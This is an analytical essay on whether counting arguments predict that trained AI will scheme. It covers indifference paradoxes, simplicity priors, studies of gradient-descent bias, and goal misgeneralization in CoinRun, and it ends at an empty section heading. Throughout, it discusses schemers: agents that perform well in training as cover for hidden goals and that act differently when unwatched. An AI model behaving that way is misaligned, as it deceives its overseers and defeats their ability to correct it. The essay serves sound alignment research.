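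In a puzzle named after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand, no way of dividing up the outcomes is obviously right. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circumference. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circumference, is longer than a side of the triangle.

- Pick two random points on the circumference and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first point. The corners divide the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if the second point lies on the arc opposite that corner. The probability is 1/3.
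- Pick a random radius and a random point along it, then draw the chord that crosses the radius at a right angle there. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies on the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
- Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies within half a radius of the centre, and that region has $(1/2)^2$ of the circle's area. The probability is 1/4.

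All three methods use the principle correctly. They disagree because "a random chord" doesn't specify a process. If we knew that a machine made the chord by spinning two pointers around the rim, the answer would be 1/3.

The probabilities we get from counting possible goals depend on how we group those goals. Suppose we sort high-scoring agents into four types: those that want what the engineers rewarded, those that want something that accompanied it, those that want the reward itself, and schemers, which score well as a means to some other goal. Schemers have a probability of 1/4 if we give each type equal probability, but nearly 1 if we give each individual goal equal probability. There is also no fixed list of individual goals. For example, it's unclear whether wanting steel staples and wanting copper staples are two goals or two varieties of one.

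In a forum comment, Belrose asks what it means to call the space of possible minds enormously broad, and how anyone could measure it without making an arbitrary choice. This doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's argument from the design space, which claims only that certain minds can exist. But anyone who uses his trillion-bit minds to estimate the probability of a paperclip maximizer has to explain why each string of bits should count equally.

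According to Belrose and Pope, most philosophers conclude that the principle of indifference is false. Michael Huemer, whom they quote, prefers to restrict it. On his view, if one quantity explains another, we may apply the principle only to the first and must derive the second's probabilities from it. For example, a factory might make cubes with sides of up to one metre. The probability that a cube's sides are shorter than half a metre is 1/2 if we are indifferent about side length, but 1/8 if we are indifferent about volume, because such a cube has a volume of less than an eighth of a cubic metre. If the factory's machine works by setting the side length, then length explains volume, and the probability is 1/2 under Huemer's rule.

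Under this rule, we could be indifferent about an agent's goal only if nothing more basic explained it. Belrose and Pope deny that a trained network's goals explain its behaviour in the required way. But even if they do, the rule forbids indifference about a trained agent's goal, because the initial weights, the data and the updates explain that goal. If we should be indifferent about anything, it is something at that level, and we would then have to work out which goals result.

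### Counting weights

Some defenders of counting arguments agree that goals and functions are the wrong things to count. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who has used such arguments himself, objected to the parody on these grounds in the comments on the essay. Gradient descent adjusts weights, and many different settings of the weights compute the same function. His example is a set of data points that lie on a line. A huge number of programs compute that line, because one can take the shortest of them and keep adding comments or other material that has no effect. Someone counting functions would count all these programs as one way to learn the line, compared with endless ways to memorize the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere.

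Suppose that all programs are $n$ bits long and that a particular function needs only $k$ of those bits. The other $n-k$ bits can take any values, so $2^{n-k}$ of the $2^n$ programs compute that function. Its share of the programs is

$$\frac{2^{\,n-k}}{2^{\,n}} = 2^{-k}$$

Each additional bit that a function needs therefore halves its share.

If we count programs instead of functions, we should expect a network to learn addition. A short program can add any two numbers, whereas Belrose and Pope calculate that a list of arbitrary answers to all 100 million problems would take up about 179 megabytes. Even a program that stored only the 992 training answers, and replied "zero" to every other problem, would need about 14,000 bits for the answers alone, since it takes 14.3 bits to pick out one of 19,999 sums. This calculation also rebuts another parody argument in the essay, that overfitting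 must be simple because an overfitted network could give the same answer to everything outside its training set.

Hubinger concedes that nobody understands the weights of real networks well enough to count them effectively. But he is right that the parody doesn't discredit every way of counting, since counting weights gives the correct result for addition.

The same count does not show that schemers are rare, because schemers, unlike overfitted networks, don't need to grow with the training data. A program that memorizes has to store something extra for every training example, so its share shrinks as examples accumulate. A schemer works out the rewarded answer to each new example from its understanding of the training process, so more examples don't make it longer. One commenter on the essay says that every goal is compatible with all the problems in training, because the best way to serve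 any goal is to scheme and give the right answers. The same commenter agrees that counting is evidence against a network being able to plan far ahead and deceive people at all. But anyone who asks what a very powerful AI would want has already assumed that it has these abilities.

### What to believe before the evidence comes in

In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith accepts that his hazy reasoning would have given substantial weight to overfitting. He thinks this would have been right before anyone had evidence about how networks behave. A person who knew all the paradoxes of indifference, but nothing about machine learning, should not have been very surprised if networks had turned out to overfit.

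He also doesn't think that the failure of one hazy prediction discredits the rest. Suppose that Bob went golfing last week, although his city has ten cinemas for every golf course. We have learned that Bob likes golf, but not much about whether he likes Chinese food. If the city is full of Chinese restaurants, it would be strange to be confident that he avoided them.

He also asks what the critics would replace indifference with. If one of a thousand people in a town is a murderer and we know nothing else, it seems reasonable to give any particular resident a probability of roughly 1 in 1,000 of being the murderer, even though nobody designed the town to work like a fair die. Critics who reject indifference should explain why this reasoning seems reasonable here but not for schemers.

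Bob's golf would tell us more about where he eats if it revealed a preference that affected both. Similarly, the success of trained networks would be evidence against scheming if the feature of gradient descent that prevents overfitting also made schemers unlikely. That feature could plausibly be a bias towards simple functions, but such a bias might favour schemers, because their goals can be very simple.

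This is a good defence of the modest claim that someone who knows nothing about gradient descent has no grounds for dismissing the possibility of scheming. Carlsmith himself says that good evidence about what gradient descent favours could quickly outweigh the evidence from counting.

### Rare under almost any measure

A measure is a rule that assigns sizes or probabilities to regions of a space, as each of Bertrand's three methods does for chords. A commenter on the essay replied to the critics that we don't need to know the correct measure on goals, because every measure that seems reasonable implies that an AI would care about something different from what humans value. Friendly goals would be common only under a measure that included a lot of detailed information about human welfare.

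If this is true, Bertrand's puzzle is much less of a problem for counting arguments. His three methods give answers that differ by at most a factor of two. If the reasonable measures on goals disagreed only about whether friendly ones make up a billionth or a trillionth of the total, we could be pessimistic without knowing which measure was right.

But the claim that friendly goals are rare on almost every measure also depends on counting, this time of measures, so it too requires a decision about which ones to count. The relevant measure is the one that describes how training works, and training contains a lot of specific information. A participant in an online discussion in 2026 made the point with an example from biology. Of all the sets of DNA that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only an extremely small fraction would give it legs, and most would produce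 something like a blob of brain tissue. Yet animals as intelligent as mice usually have legs, because evolution does not draw genomes at random, and legs are useful to animals that have to move on land.

Legs, like steering wheels, are therefore rare among possible designs but common among actual ones. The same may not be true of friendliness. Natural selection can act on whether an animal has legs because legs change how it moves. Training acts on an agent's behaviour, but a friendly agent and a schemer may behave the same way until training is over. The person who proposed the example concluded only that we don't know how hard it is to create a process that reliably produces AI that won't kill us.

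### An illustration with description lengths

A possibility's rarity matters less when there is evidence about it. If a bent coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its probability of heads is close to 0.6, even though values that close are a small fraction of the possible ones. We can combine counting goals with evidence about them by giving each goal a prior probability that halves with every extra bit in its description, as in the count of programs, and then updating on the results of training.

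The numbers in the following illustration are invented. Suppose that the engineers want their factory agent to make usable paperclips, that a rival goal is to make bent wire of any kind, and that the intended goal takes 30 more bits to describe. If $D$ is the fact that the agent has done well in training, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{intended} \mid D)}{P(\text{rival} \mid D)} = 2^{-30} \times \frac{P(D \mid \text{intended})}{P(D \mid \text{rival})}$$

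Since $2^{30}$ is 1,073,741,824, the intended goal starts at odds of about one to a billion. As long as paperclips are the only bent wire the factory can make, both goals lead to the same behaviour, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however long training continues.

Now the engineers add a shift in which the machines can also make bent scrap, which is quicker to produce and earns no reward. An agent that wanted bent wire would make scrap and score badly. If such an agent had no chance of doing well, this one shift would rule out the rival goal. If it had a one-in-a-trillion chance of doing well by accident, the odds would become about 930 to 1 in favour of the intended goal. Something similar happened in a real experiment, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go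 right instead of to collect the coin. Placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem.

Ruling out one rival may leave many others, and it is here that numbers matter. The probability of the intended goal depends on the combined weight of all the rivals that would also have done well:

$$P(\text{intended} \mid D) = \frac{2^{-L_0}}{2^{-L_0} + \sum_r 2^{-L_r}}$$

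where $L_0$ is the length in bits of the intended goal and $L_r$ is the length of each surviving rival $r$. A thousand rivals that each take 10 more bits than the intended goal would together have about the same weight as it does. A million rivals that each take 30 more bits would together have less than a thousandth of its weight. How many rivals there are tells us very little until we know how much weight each one has.

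If the rival is a schemer, the extra shift makes no difference, because an agent that wants staples and makes paperclips only to get through training will ignore the scrap and make paperclips. Adding more shifts will leave the odds at one to a billion unless scheming lowers the agent's performance or the engineers find evidence other than its behaviour.

The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the 30-bit figure, and there are reasons to doubt it. The length of a description depends on the language, and a language with a single symbol for human welfare would make it a very simple goal. Carlsmith suspects that the difference in simplicity between goals would be small in a capable model anyway. A model that knows a lot about the world will already have a concept of what its trainers want, whatever its own goal is, so it needs extra information only to direct its motivations at this concept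 instead of another. If the model had $2^{50}$ concepts, it could label each one with a string of 50 bits. At one bit per parameter, aiming at a typical concept would take at most 50 more parameters than aiming at the simplest, or one twenty-billionth of the capacity of a trillion-parameter model.

Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on the measure. Using 50 fewer parameters seems far too small a change to affect a model's score. But if each additional bit halves a goal's probability, a goal that is 50 bits simpler is about a quadrillion times as likely. Carlsmith does not assume that gradient descent selects models in proportion to their simplicity, and counting possible goals cannot establish that it does.

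Engineers can still use a count to judge whether good results in training are enough to show what an agent wants. They are not enough if many different goals would have led to the same results. To say how probable each of those goals is, we need to know how gradient descent weights them. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Rejecting the principle of indifference removes one reason for a high estimate, but it doesn't supply a reason for one that low. Their estimate has to rest on their claims about which functions gradient descent favours, and their essay only sketches those claims.

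## Which goals gradient descent favours and which it leaves open

Nobody has directly measured how strongly gradient descent favours different goals. Researchers have measured which solutions it favours in simpler systems, mostly networks that sort images into two classes, by training thousands of copies and counting how often each solution appears. The results help explain why trained networks rarely overfit and give some idea of when training will settle on the wrong goal.

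### Many weights, few functions

A network with more weights than training examples can fit those examples in infinitely many ways, but some of the resulting functions correspond to far more weight settings than others.

The effect appears even in a network small enough to count by hand. Suppose a network takes one number, $x$, and has two hidden units. Each unit multiplies $x$ by a weight, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and multiplies what is left by a second weight. The network adds the two results:

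$$f(x) = a_1 \max(0,\, b_1 x) + a_2 \max(0,\, b_2 x)$$

If each of the four weights can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 81 settings, but they compute only 13 different functions. Now add a single training example, which requires an output of 1 when $x$ is 1. Fourteen settings fit it, and they compute three functions:

| Function | Output for negative $x$ | Weight settings |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 0 | 10 |
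| Straight line | $x$ | 2 |
| V shape | $-x$ | 2 |

If the three functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of one third, but drawing one of the fourteen settings at random gives the ramp about 71 per cent of the time. The ramp needs only one hidden unit, and five of the nine possible settings of the other unit make it output nothing. The straight line and the V shape need both units, so they leave no weights free. A short program has the same advantage as the ramp, because the space left over can be filled with meaningless padding in many ways.

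In general, let $P(f)$ be the probability that random weights compute the function $f$. If we discard all the weights that fail to fit the training data $S$, the probability of each surviving function is

$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{\sum_{g \text{ fits } S} P(g)}$$

Statisticians call this a Bayesian posterior. Gradient descent doesn't draw weights at random, so it might favour quite different functions.

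### Does gradient descent behave like random sampling?

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared how often training produces each function with how often random weights that fit the training data compute it. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual kind of gradient descent, which uses a small random batch of data at each step.) In their main experiment, a network trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits until it classified them all correctly as even or odd, and then classified 100 new ones. Two networks that gave the same 100 answers counted as the same function, so there were $2^{100}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, functions that training could have produced. They trained the network a million times, each time from fresh random weights, and estimated the frequencies for random weights using an approximation that becomes exact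 for infinitely wide networks.

The same few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the results under either method. The two probabilities for a given function typically agreed to within a factor of ten, even though the average function had a probability of only about $10^{-30}$. The favoured functions were also accurate. Only about one in $10^{25}$ of the possible functions makes three or fewer mistakes on the 100 new images, but the trained networks averaged 1.88 mistakes and the random samples 1.61. The two methods showed similar agreement on pictures of clothing, on film reviews and with several variants of gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the structure of the network is the main reason training finds good functions, and that the details of gradient descent have a secondary effect.

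In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) found networks by "guess-and-check", drawing random weights until some classified every training example correctly. This is feasible only with very few examples, but in that setting the networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent.

A year later, Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in this comparison. They produced 2,000 networks by each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had chosen, gradient descent reached 83.6 per cent accuracy on new images and random search 82.8 per cent. But those starting weights were unusually large, which made the network's outputs large. As soon as its answers were right, the loss was close to zero, so the gradient almost vanished and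 learning stopped. With standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3 per cent, while the change made no difference to random search. Using wider networks also improved the results of gradient descent but had little effect on those of random search.

So gradient descent has a substantial bias of its own, at least when data are scarce. This limits how far Mingard and colleagues' conclusion extends but doesn't refute it, since they used 10,000 images where Peleg and Hein used 16. The architecture also matters. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that random search still succeeds with a different loss function, but not with an architecture that lacks the usual network's bias towards simple functions.

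Recent theory supports a similarly mixed answer. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorization, a simplified kind of network that reconstructs a table of numbers from a few measurements. It proves that, for certain activation functions, guess-and-check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it is no better than ignoring the training data. Earlier proofs showed that gradient descent does well in such cases. But the paper also proves that, in a linear version of the problem, making the network deeper improves guess-and-check until it is perfect.

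In October 2026, Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more favourable result for random search in networks of the common type used in the toy example. Suppose that a small network, $w$ units wide and $d$ layers deep, could explain the data. If we pick at random from all the larger networks, of width $W$ and depth $D$, that fit $n$ examples, then with high probability

$$\text{error rate} \;\lesssim\; \frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

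ignoring constants and logarithms. The error rate here is the chance that the network's answer to a new input misses the truth by more than a set tolerance. The proof depends on the fact that a small network fits inside a large one in a vast number of ways, which together take up much more of the weight space than the networks that fit the data and fail elsewhere. The bound gets weaker as $W$ grows, so it provides no comfort about an extremely wide network with little data.

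### Poisoned networks and the role of data

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2019) describes how Goldstein's group made its deliberately bad networks. The group "poisoned" them by adding an extra loss term that fell when the network misclassified a separate set of images. On photographs of house numbers, a normal network and a poisoned one both got every training image right, but the normal network was 97.1 per cent accurate on new images and the poisoned one 28.2 per cent.

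Huang and colleagues investigated why ordinary training misses the poisoned solutions by measuring how far they could move the weights in random directions before the loss rose above a threshold. The region around a good solution had at least $10^{10{,}000}$ times the volume of the region around a bad one. A small difference in width can produce a ratio this large when a network has many weights. In a network with 269,722 weights, the size of one they trained, a region 9 per cent wider in every direction has about $1.09^{269{,}722}$, or roughly $10^{10{,}095}$, times the volume.

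Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, repeated the poisoning test on two other standard image datasets. Poisoned solutions were again smaller, except in some runs with very little poison, which may be due to measurement error. These size estimates are rough because they only cover points reachable in a straight line from the solution.

But their main experiment showed that solutions in larger regions are not always more accurate. They took networks trained on a full dataset and measured the size of their regions under the loss for a small part of it. These networks fitted the small dataset and were far more accurate on new images than networks trained on it alone. But they occupied much smaller regions, and training on the small dataset never found them. Adding data shrank nearly all the regions, but those around the less accurate solutions shrank faster, until the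 regions around the more accurate solutions were relatively large. In two artificial tasks, though, training found solutions in smaller regions than those of networks trained on more data, so volume does not explain every result.

If goals behave the same way, training could be unlikely to produce an agent with the intended goal, even though that agent would fit the training data perfectly, because another goal that also fits takes up more of the weight space. More data would help if it ruled out that other goal. These experiments concern image classifiers and arithmetic, so extending them to goals is a guess, but a set of experiments with video games fits that guess well.

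### The coin at the end of the level

The agent that learned to go right instead of collecting a coin was playing CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past monsters and other obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave it a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and nothing for anything else. When they moved the coin from its usual place at the far right to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, dodging the obstacles as skilfully as before.

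In goal misgeneralization, an agent in a new situation competently pursues an unintended goal that fitted the training data as well as the intended one. The agent's competence distinguishes this from an ordinary breakdown. Langosco and colleagues make the distinction precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, that it is heading for some goal or that it is following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, this test gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed for an agent that kept going to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed.

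The reward was specified correctly, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But going right earned the same reward in every training level and was apparently easier to learn. The basic update rule for reinforcement learning may explain why the agent never corrected itself. The rule multiplies each change to the weights by $R - b$, the reward minus its average. Once the agent reaches the coin every time, that difference is zero and learning stops, whether the agent is pursuing the coin or just going right.

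Next, Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random position in a small share of the training levels. With a share of just 2 per cent, the agent went for the coin much more reliably in the new levels, and larger shares helped further. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), used 100,000 training levels, and 2 per cent of those would be 2,000. An agent that ignored the coin would often go unrewarded in such levels, so $R$ and $b$ would again differ in a way it could learn from. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues spread the coins over only the rightmost fifth of each level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere.

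Results from other games in the same set of experiments were less encouraging. An agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, long after going to the corner had stopped being a perfect strategy.

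In another maze, an agent was trained to reach a yellow line. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Nothing in its training had determined whether colour or shape mattered, and an engineer who hadn't considered the difference could not have predicted this preference.

A third game had chests and keys, and the agent was rewarded for opening chests. In training there were two chests for every key, so it made sense to pick up every key. When there were two keys for every chest, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It had apparently learned to value keys for their own sake. The agent picks up keys more often than it opens chests, which may have made collecting keys easier to learn.

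### Many ways to do well in training

In the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI could steer towards something other than what it was trained to steer towards because there are many ways to perform well in training. CoinRun is a clear example, and their explanation doesn't require a flaw in the reward.

A critic of this argument drew the opposite lesson from CoinRun, pointing out that a little variety in the levels was enough to change what the agent learned. The agent could instead have learned to fetch the coin in exactly those 2,000 levels and run right in all the others, or any of a huge number of stranger rules that fitted the same examples. Those rules all seem more complicated than "get the coin". The measurements of image classifiers suggest why the extra complexity matters, since a network that has to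 store thousands of exceptions has few weights left free.

One reply was again that most goals are unwanted under any reasonable measure, including one that favours simple goals. The critic asked why the same reasoning wouldn't rule out everything deep learning already does well. For instance, language models taught to follow instructions using English examples also follow instructions in other languages.

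The critic is right that "many goals fit" is not enough to predict failure. Anyone using the argument has to name a rival goal, or a kind of goal, that training would favour and the available data would not exclude. In CoinRun, this is easy if the coin is always at the end of the level during training, but hard once the coin's position varies.

But the engineers also have to know what to vary. Langosco and colleagues knew that the coin's position was the problem because they had arranged it. An engineer training an agent to run a company cannot list everything that coincides with good performance, and some of those things may not vary until the agent has much more power than it had in training. Extra variety would not expose a schemer either, because a schemer would fetch the coin wherever it was placed.

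Engineers may not need a reward for every new situation. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned to go for the coin after further training on levels where the coin was in new places. The agent needed to see those levels but received no reward information on them.

### Whether simple goals have an advantage

Several writers use simplicity to predict an agent's goals. In an early example, Bostrom remarked that it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values, but he was thinking of goals that designers had to specify.

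A goal that is easy to specify is not necessarily easy to learn. "Get the coin" is as short as "go right", and the agent in CoinRun was rewarded only for getting the coin, but it learned to go right. Similarly, a language model would be unlikely to acquire the goal of counting grains of sand, however simple that goal is, unless something in training made it useful.

Belrose and Pope object that "simple" has no fixed meaning in these arguments. It could mean "having a short description" in a language that gives short descriptions to likely things. Calling a goal simple then only repeats that it is likely, and our intuitions about which goals are simple are no evidence of which goals are likely. Or it could refer to the biases that networks have, which we can only learn by studying networks. These biases can differ from our intuitions. Most people would call a straight line simpler than a ramp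 with a bend in it, but in the toy network with two hidden units, the straight line takes two units and the ramp takes one, so random weights that fit the example compute the ramp five times as often.

Belrose and Pope think that the known biases make scheming less likely. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with the long chains of reasoning that scheming requires. Networks also favour functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly, but a schemer has to change its behaviour completely when it notices a subtle sign that nobody is watching.

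Neither point is strong evidence about current language models. These models can write out a long chain of reasoning one step at a time, so a single pass through the network doesn't have to contain all of it. They also change their behaviour completely in response to small changes in the input, such as adding the word "not" to an instruction. The bias towards smooth functions may well exist, but training has overcome it wherever the task required it to.

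Richard Ngo made a different simplicity argument in 2024. His first premise is that AIs represent the world in more compressed ways as they become more intelligent, much as a physicist covers many facts with one equation. His second is that the simplest goals resemble that of a "squiggle maximizer", which fills the universe with copies of some tiny pattern. If the compression applies to goals as well as beliefs, and the trend continues, AIs' goals will move towards something like maximizing squiggles. Ngo allows that the trend may break down at very high levels of intelligence.

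One commenter objected that a better theory of the world should change how an agent describes its goal without changing the goal. Someone who learns that water is H₂O doesn't start to want something simpler than a drink. Ngo replied that goals and beliefs are not cleanly separated. He said that in people, wanting something is often much like a deep-rooted belief that it would be good. He also notices his own mind trying to simplify his moral goals much as it simplifies his beliefs.

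Another objection seems more serious. A more intelligent agent may represent any given thing more compactly, but it also represents many things that a less intelligent agent doesn't represent at all. A dog's goals seem more complex than those of a single-celled paramecium, and a person's more complex than a dog's. The mathematician Terence Tao has goals, such as proving particular theorems, that most people couldn't state. If intelligence adds new goals as well as compressing old ones, an agent's goals could become more complex overall. Ngo's premises don't determine which effect would be larger, and the animal examples count against squiggles.

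Ngo also gives a good reason to reject the independence reading of the orthogonality thesis. If goals and intelligence were uncorrelated, a superintelligence would be as likely as a human to have goals involving confused concepts such as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things.

### What training selects

In late 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, AI safety researchers at Redwood Research, proposed a "behavioral selection model" of AI motivations. It starts from the causes of an agent's behaviour rather than the simplicity of its goals. An agent's motivations affect its behaviour, its behaviour affects its reward, and its reward affects which motivations training strengthens. We should therefore expect an agent to have motivations that led it to behave in ways training reinforced.

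Suppose the counter in the paperclip factory also registers bent clips, which are quicker to make. An agent that wants usable paperclips will receive less reward than one that wants a high reading on the counter. Even a small difference can decide the outcome if it persists. If each update increased the influence of the second motivation by 1 per cent relative to the first, its relative influence would grow by a factor of $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, after 1,000 updates. Training favours the unintended motivation here because the engineers rewarded the wrong thing, which is a different problem from the one in CoinRun.

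If the engineers repair the counter, several kinds of motivation lead to equally good results:

- The agent may want something that contributes to a high score, such as usable paperclips, or the score itself.
- The agent may be a schemer that wants something else later, such as a universe full of staples.
- The agent may have no overall aim, only a patchwork of habits and local drives, such as ordering wire when the stock is low and clearing the belt when it jams, that together produce as many paperclips as any single goal would.

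Selection on behaviour cannot distinguish between motivations that always produce the same behaviour. In the arithmetic above, the growth factor would be exactly 1, so their relative influence would not change. Which of them dominates depends on the inductive bias of the network and of gradient descent, and on what pretraining had already put in the weights.

The model is therefore most informative about the motivations that training eliminates. Training would eliminate an agent that wanted to close the factory this afternoon, or one that still wanted bent wire after bent wire stopped earning rewards. Most of the random goals found across the space of possible minds would disappear in the same way, unless the agent were capable enough to pursue them by scheming. Even if the reward is perfect, the model gives no general reason to expect the goal the engineers intended over the other goals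 that remain.

It can also be hard to tell which motivation an agent has. The CoinRun agent had an "actor" that chose its moves and a "critic" that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no detectable difference. Langosco and colleagues then altered the game so the character could walk through that wall. If being at the wall had been the agent's goal, as the critic's estimates suggested, it should have stopped there. It reached the wall 114 times and walked through every time, continuing to the right.

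## Whether goals and abilities are built separately

The CoinRun agent learned both its skill at dodging monsters and its habit of running right in one round of training with one reward. Early writers on AI risk often described a different process, in which a team would first build an intelligent system and then load a utility function into it.

Ben Garfinkel gave the name "process orthogonality thesis" to the assumption that the process that gives a system its capabilities is orthogonal to the process that gives it its goals. He argued that proponents of the orthogonality thesis relied on this assumption when they moved from what is possible to what is likely. If the assumption holds, engineers could succeed completely at making a system intelligent and still get its goal badly wrong.

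Garfinkel thinks goals and abilities are usually not built separately. He uses "goal" loosely: a system has a goal if it is sometimes useful to think of the system as trying to achieve it. Any agent takes shape through a series of changes, such as a programmer's edits, updates to a network's weights or genetic mutations. If goals and abilities were built separately, we could sort these changes into those that affect abilities and those that affect goals. In practice, he says, a great many affect both, and nobody can cleanly separate "capability genes" from "goal genes".

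Richard Ngo found it unclear what "orthogonal" means for processes and proposed two conditions:

- The overall process contains two subprocesses, which may run at the same time. One builds intelligence into the system, and the other builds in goals.
- Engineers could vary greatly how intelligent the system becomes, or which goals it gets, without much effect on how well the other subprocess works.

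If $x$ stands for everything that engineers do to make the system intelligent, and $y$ for everything they do to give it a goal, the second condition amounts to

$$C(x, y) \approx C(x) \quad\text{and}\quad G(x, y) \approx G(y)$$

where $C$ is the system's capability and $G$ its goal. These equations concern what would happen if the engineers acted differently, whereas the independence reading concerns what an observer can infer. The two can come apart. A company that could give any goal to any system might choose to give harmless goals only to its most capable ones. Process orthogonality would be true of its methods, yet anyone who learned how capable a system was would learn something about its goal.

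Ngo's main point is that the claim can be true of one way of building agents and false of another.

### Five ways to build an agent

Process orthogonality is true of a simple search program. Monte Carlo tree search, a method that many game-playing programs use, simulates sequences of moves and spends more time on the promising ones. Its intelligence comes roughly from the search, and its goal comes from the scores it assigns to final positions. If a programmer reverses the sign of every score, the program becomes very good at finding ways to lose.

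Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a harder case. Its designers also used search, but guided it with many rules of thumb about chess. Garfinkel guesses that a minus sign in the code could produce a machine that played to lose and was still fairly capable, though less good at losing than it had been at winning. Ngo stresses that the rules of thumb would have to change before Deep Blue could pursue a different objective intelligently. Both can be right, because rules for winning are unusually useful for losing. Rules about protecting the king would give little help to a machine whose goal was to finish every game with its knights in the corners.

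In reinforcement learning, an agent can learn its behaviour directly from reward, without a separate planner. For example, suppose a corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. An agent starts in cell 3, there is a reward of 1 in cell 5, and each step of delay reduces the reward's value by 10%. If the agent steps right, it can reach the reward in two steps, for a value of $0.9^2 = 0.81$. If it steps left and then turns back, it needs four steps, for a value of $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$.

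A planner uses a map of the corridor and a record of where the reward is to work out the values of going left and going right before it moves. If someone moves the reward to cell 1 and updates the record, the values swap, and the planner goes left on its next move. A learned policy may contain only a probability of going right, which training has raised to 99 per cent, with no part that refers to the reward. The agent then still goes right 99 times in 100 after the reward moves, as the CoinRun agent did on a larger scale.

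The agent can relearn, but slowly, because it has to go left before it can be rewarded for doing so. Suppose it commits to one direction per attempt, a single weight sets the log-odds of going right, and the reinforcement learning update has a step size of 0.1 and no baseline. The agent would then need roughly 1,100 more attempts before it went left half the time.

Learning from reward also limits which goals can accompany high intelligence. Ngo observes that even if an agent learned to pursue exactly what its engineers rewarded, the task would have to be demanding enough to teach it something. An agent rewarded for pressing one green button would never learn to schedule repairs or order wire. The training data also limit goals, because nobody can give an agent a goal involving things it has never encountered in any form.

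Someone asked Garfinkel whether DeepMind's success in mastering many Atari games with general learning methods supported process orthogonality. He accepted that some research and hardware are useful for almost any goal. But when engineers use them to train a new agent, that agent's abilities and goals still develop together.

Ngo thought that pretraining followed by post-training might come closer to satisfying the thesis. He found it conceivable that pretraining on text would supply most of a model's abilities and post-training most of its goals. He called it an open question how much pretraining would also shape goals and post-training would also add abilities. Short fine-tuning runs can change a model's apparent values while leaving most of its abilities in place, which supports the view that the two are built separately. But today's developers also use post-training to teach models to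 reason at length, use tools and finish long tasks, so the same rewards shape both what a model can do and what it tends to aim at.

The two stages are entangled in another way. Developers often penalize a model for straying too far from its pretrained behaviour. As *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* points out, this makes reinforcement learning a kind of Bayesian inference, in which the pretrained model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. The ideal result is

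$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\; e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the pretrained model's probabilities, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Engineers can change $R$ without touching $\pi_0$, but the model's behaviour depends on the product of the two. If the pretrained model is a million times less likely to produce one output than another, the rarer output needs an extra reward of about $13.8\beta$ to become equally probable. The same reward can therefore have different effects on two models with different pretraining.

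Ngo's last case is an agent that plans in detail and passes each predicted outcome to a separate network, a reward model, for scoring. If engineers can train the reward model on its own and plug it in, they can also replace it, as they can replace the record of the reward's location in the corridor planner. But the reward model has to be able to interpret the planner's predictions. If the planner has learned to represent a future factory as a thousand numbers, a reward model trained only on photographs of factories cannot score it. Training the two together solves this problem, and Ngo expects it to have significant advantages, but engineers can then no longer separate them cleanly.

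### Learning together and failing apart

Garfinkel finds it reassuring that abilities and goals develop together. Ngo is more doubtful, because whether this is reassuring depends on which goals develop along with high ability.

A commenter on his post agreed that a strong version of process orthogonality is wrong, since an agent has to learn a goal that leads to good behaviour in training, but argued that capabilities might still progress faster than alignment. When an agent enters a new situation, it can keep or lose its competence, and it can also keep or lose the goal its engineers intended. If the two could not vary separately, the commenter said, much of the argument for expecting trained agents to have the wrong goals would fail.

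The CoinRun result supports the commenter's view. The training was about as far from process orthogonality as possible, yet in the new levels the agent kept its skills and ran past the coin. A training process can tie an agent's goal closely to its abilities without determining which of several goals the agent learns.

Ngo conceded that process orthogonality is "somewhat true", in the way a physicist's simplified model is. Some interventions affect only capabilities and others only alignment. He thinks the simplification breaks down on closer inspection, for example when engineers choose the sequence of tasks meant to make an agent generally intelligent.

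### The cost of being able to serve any goal

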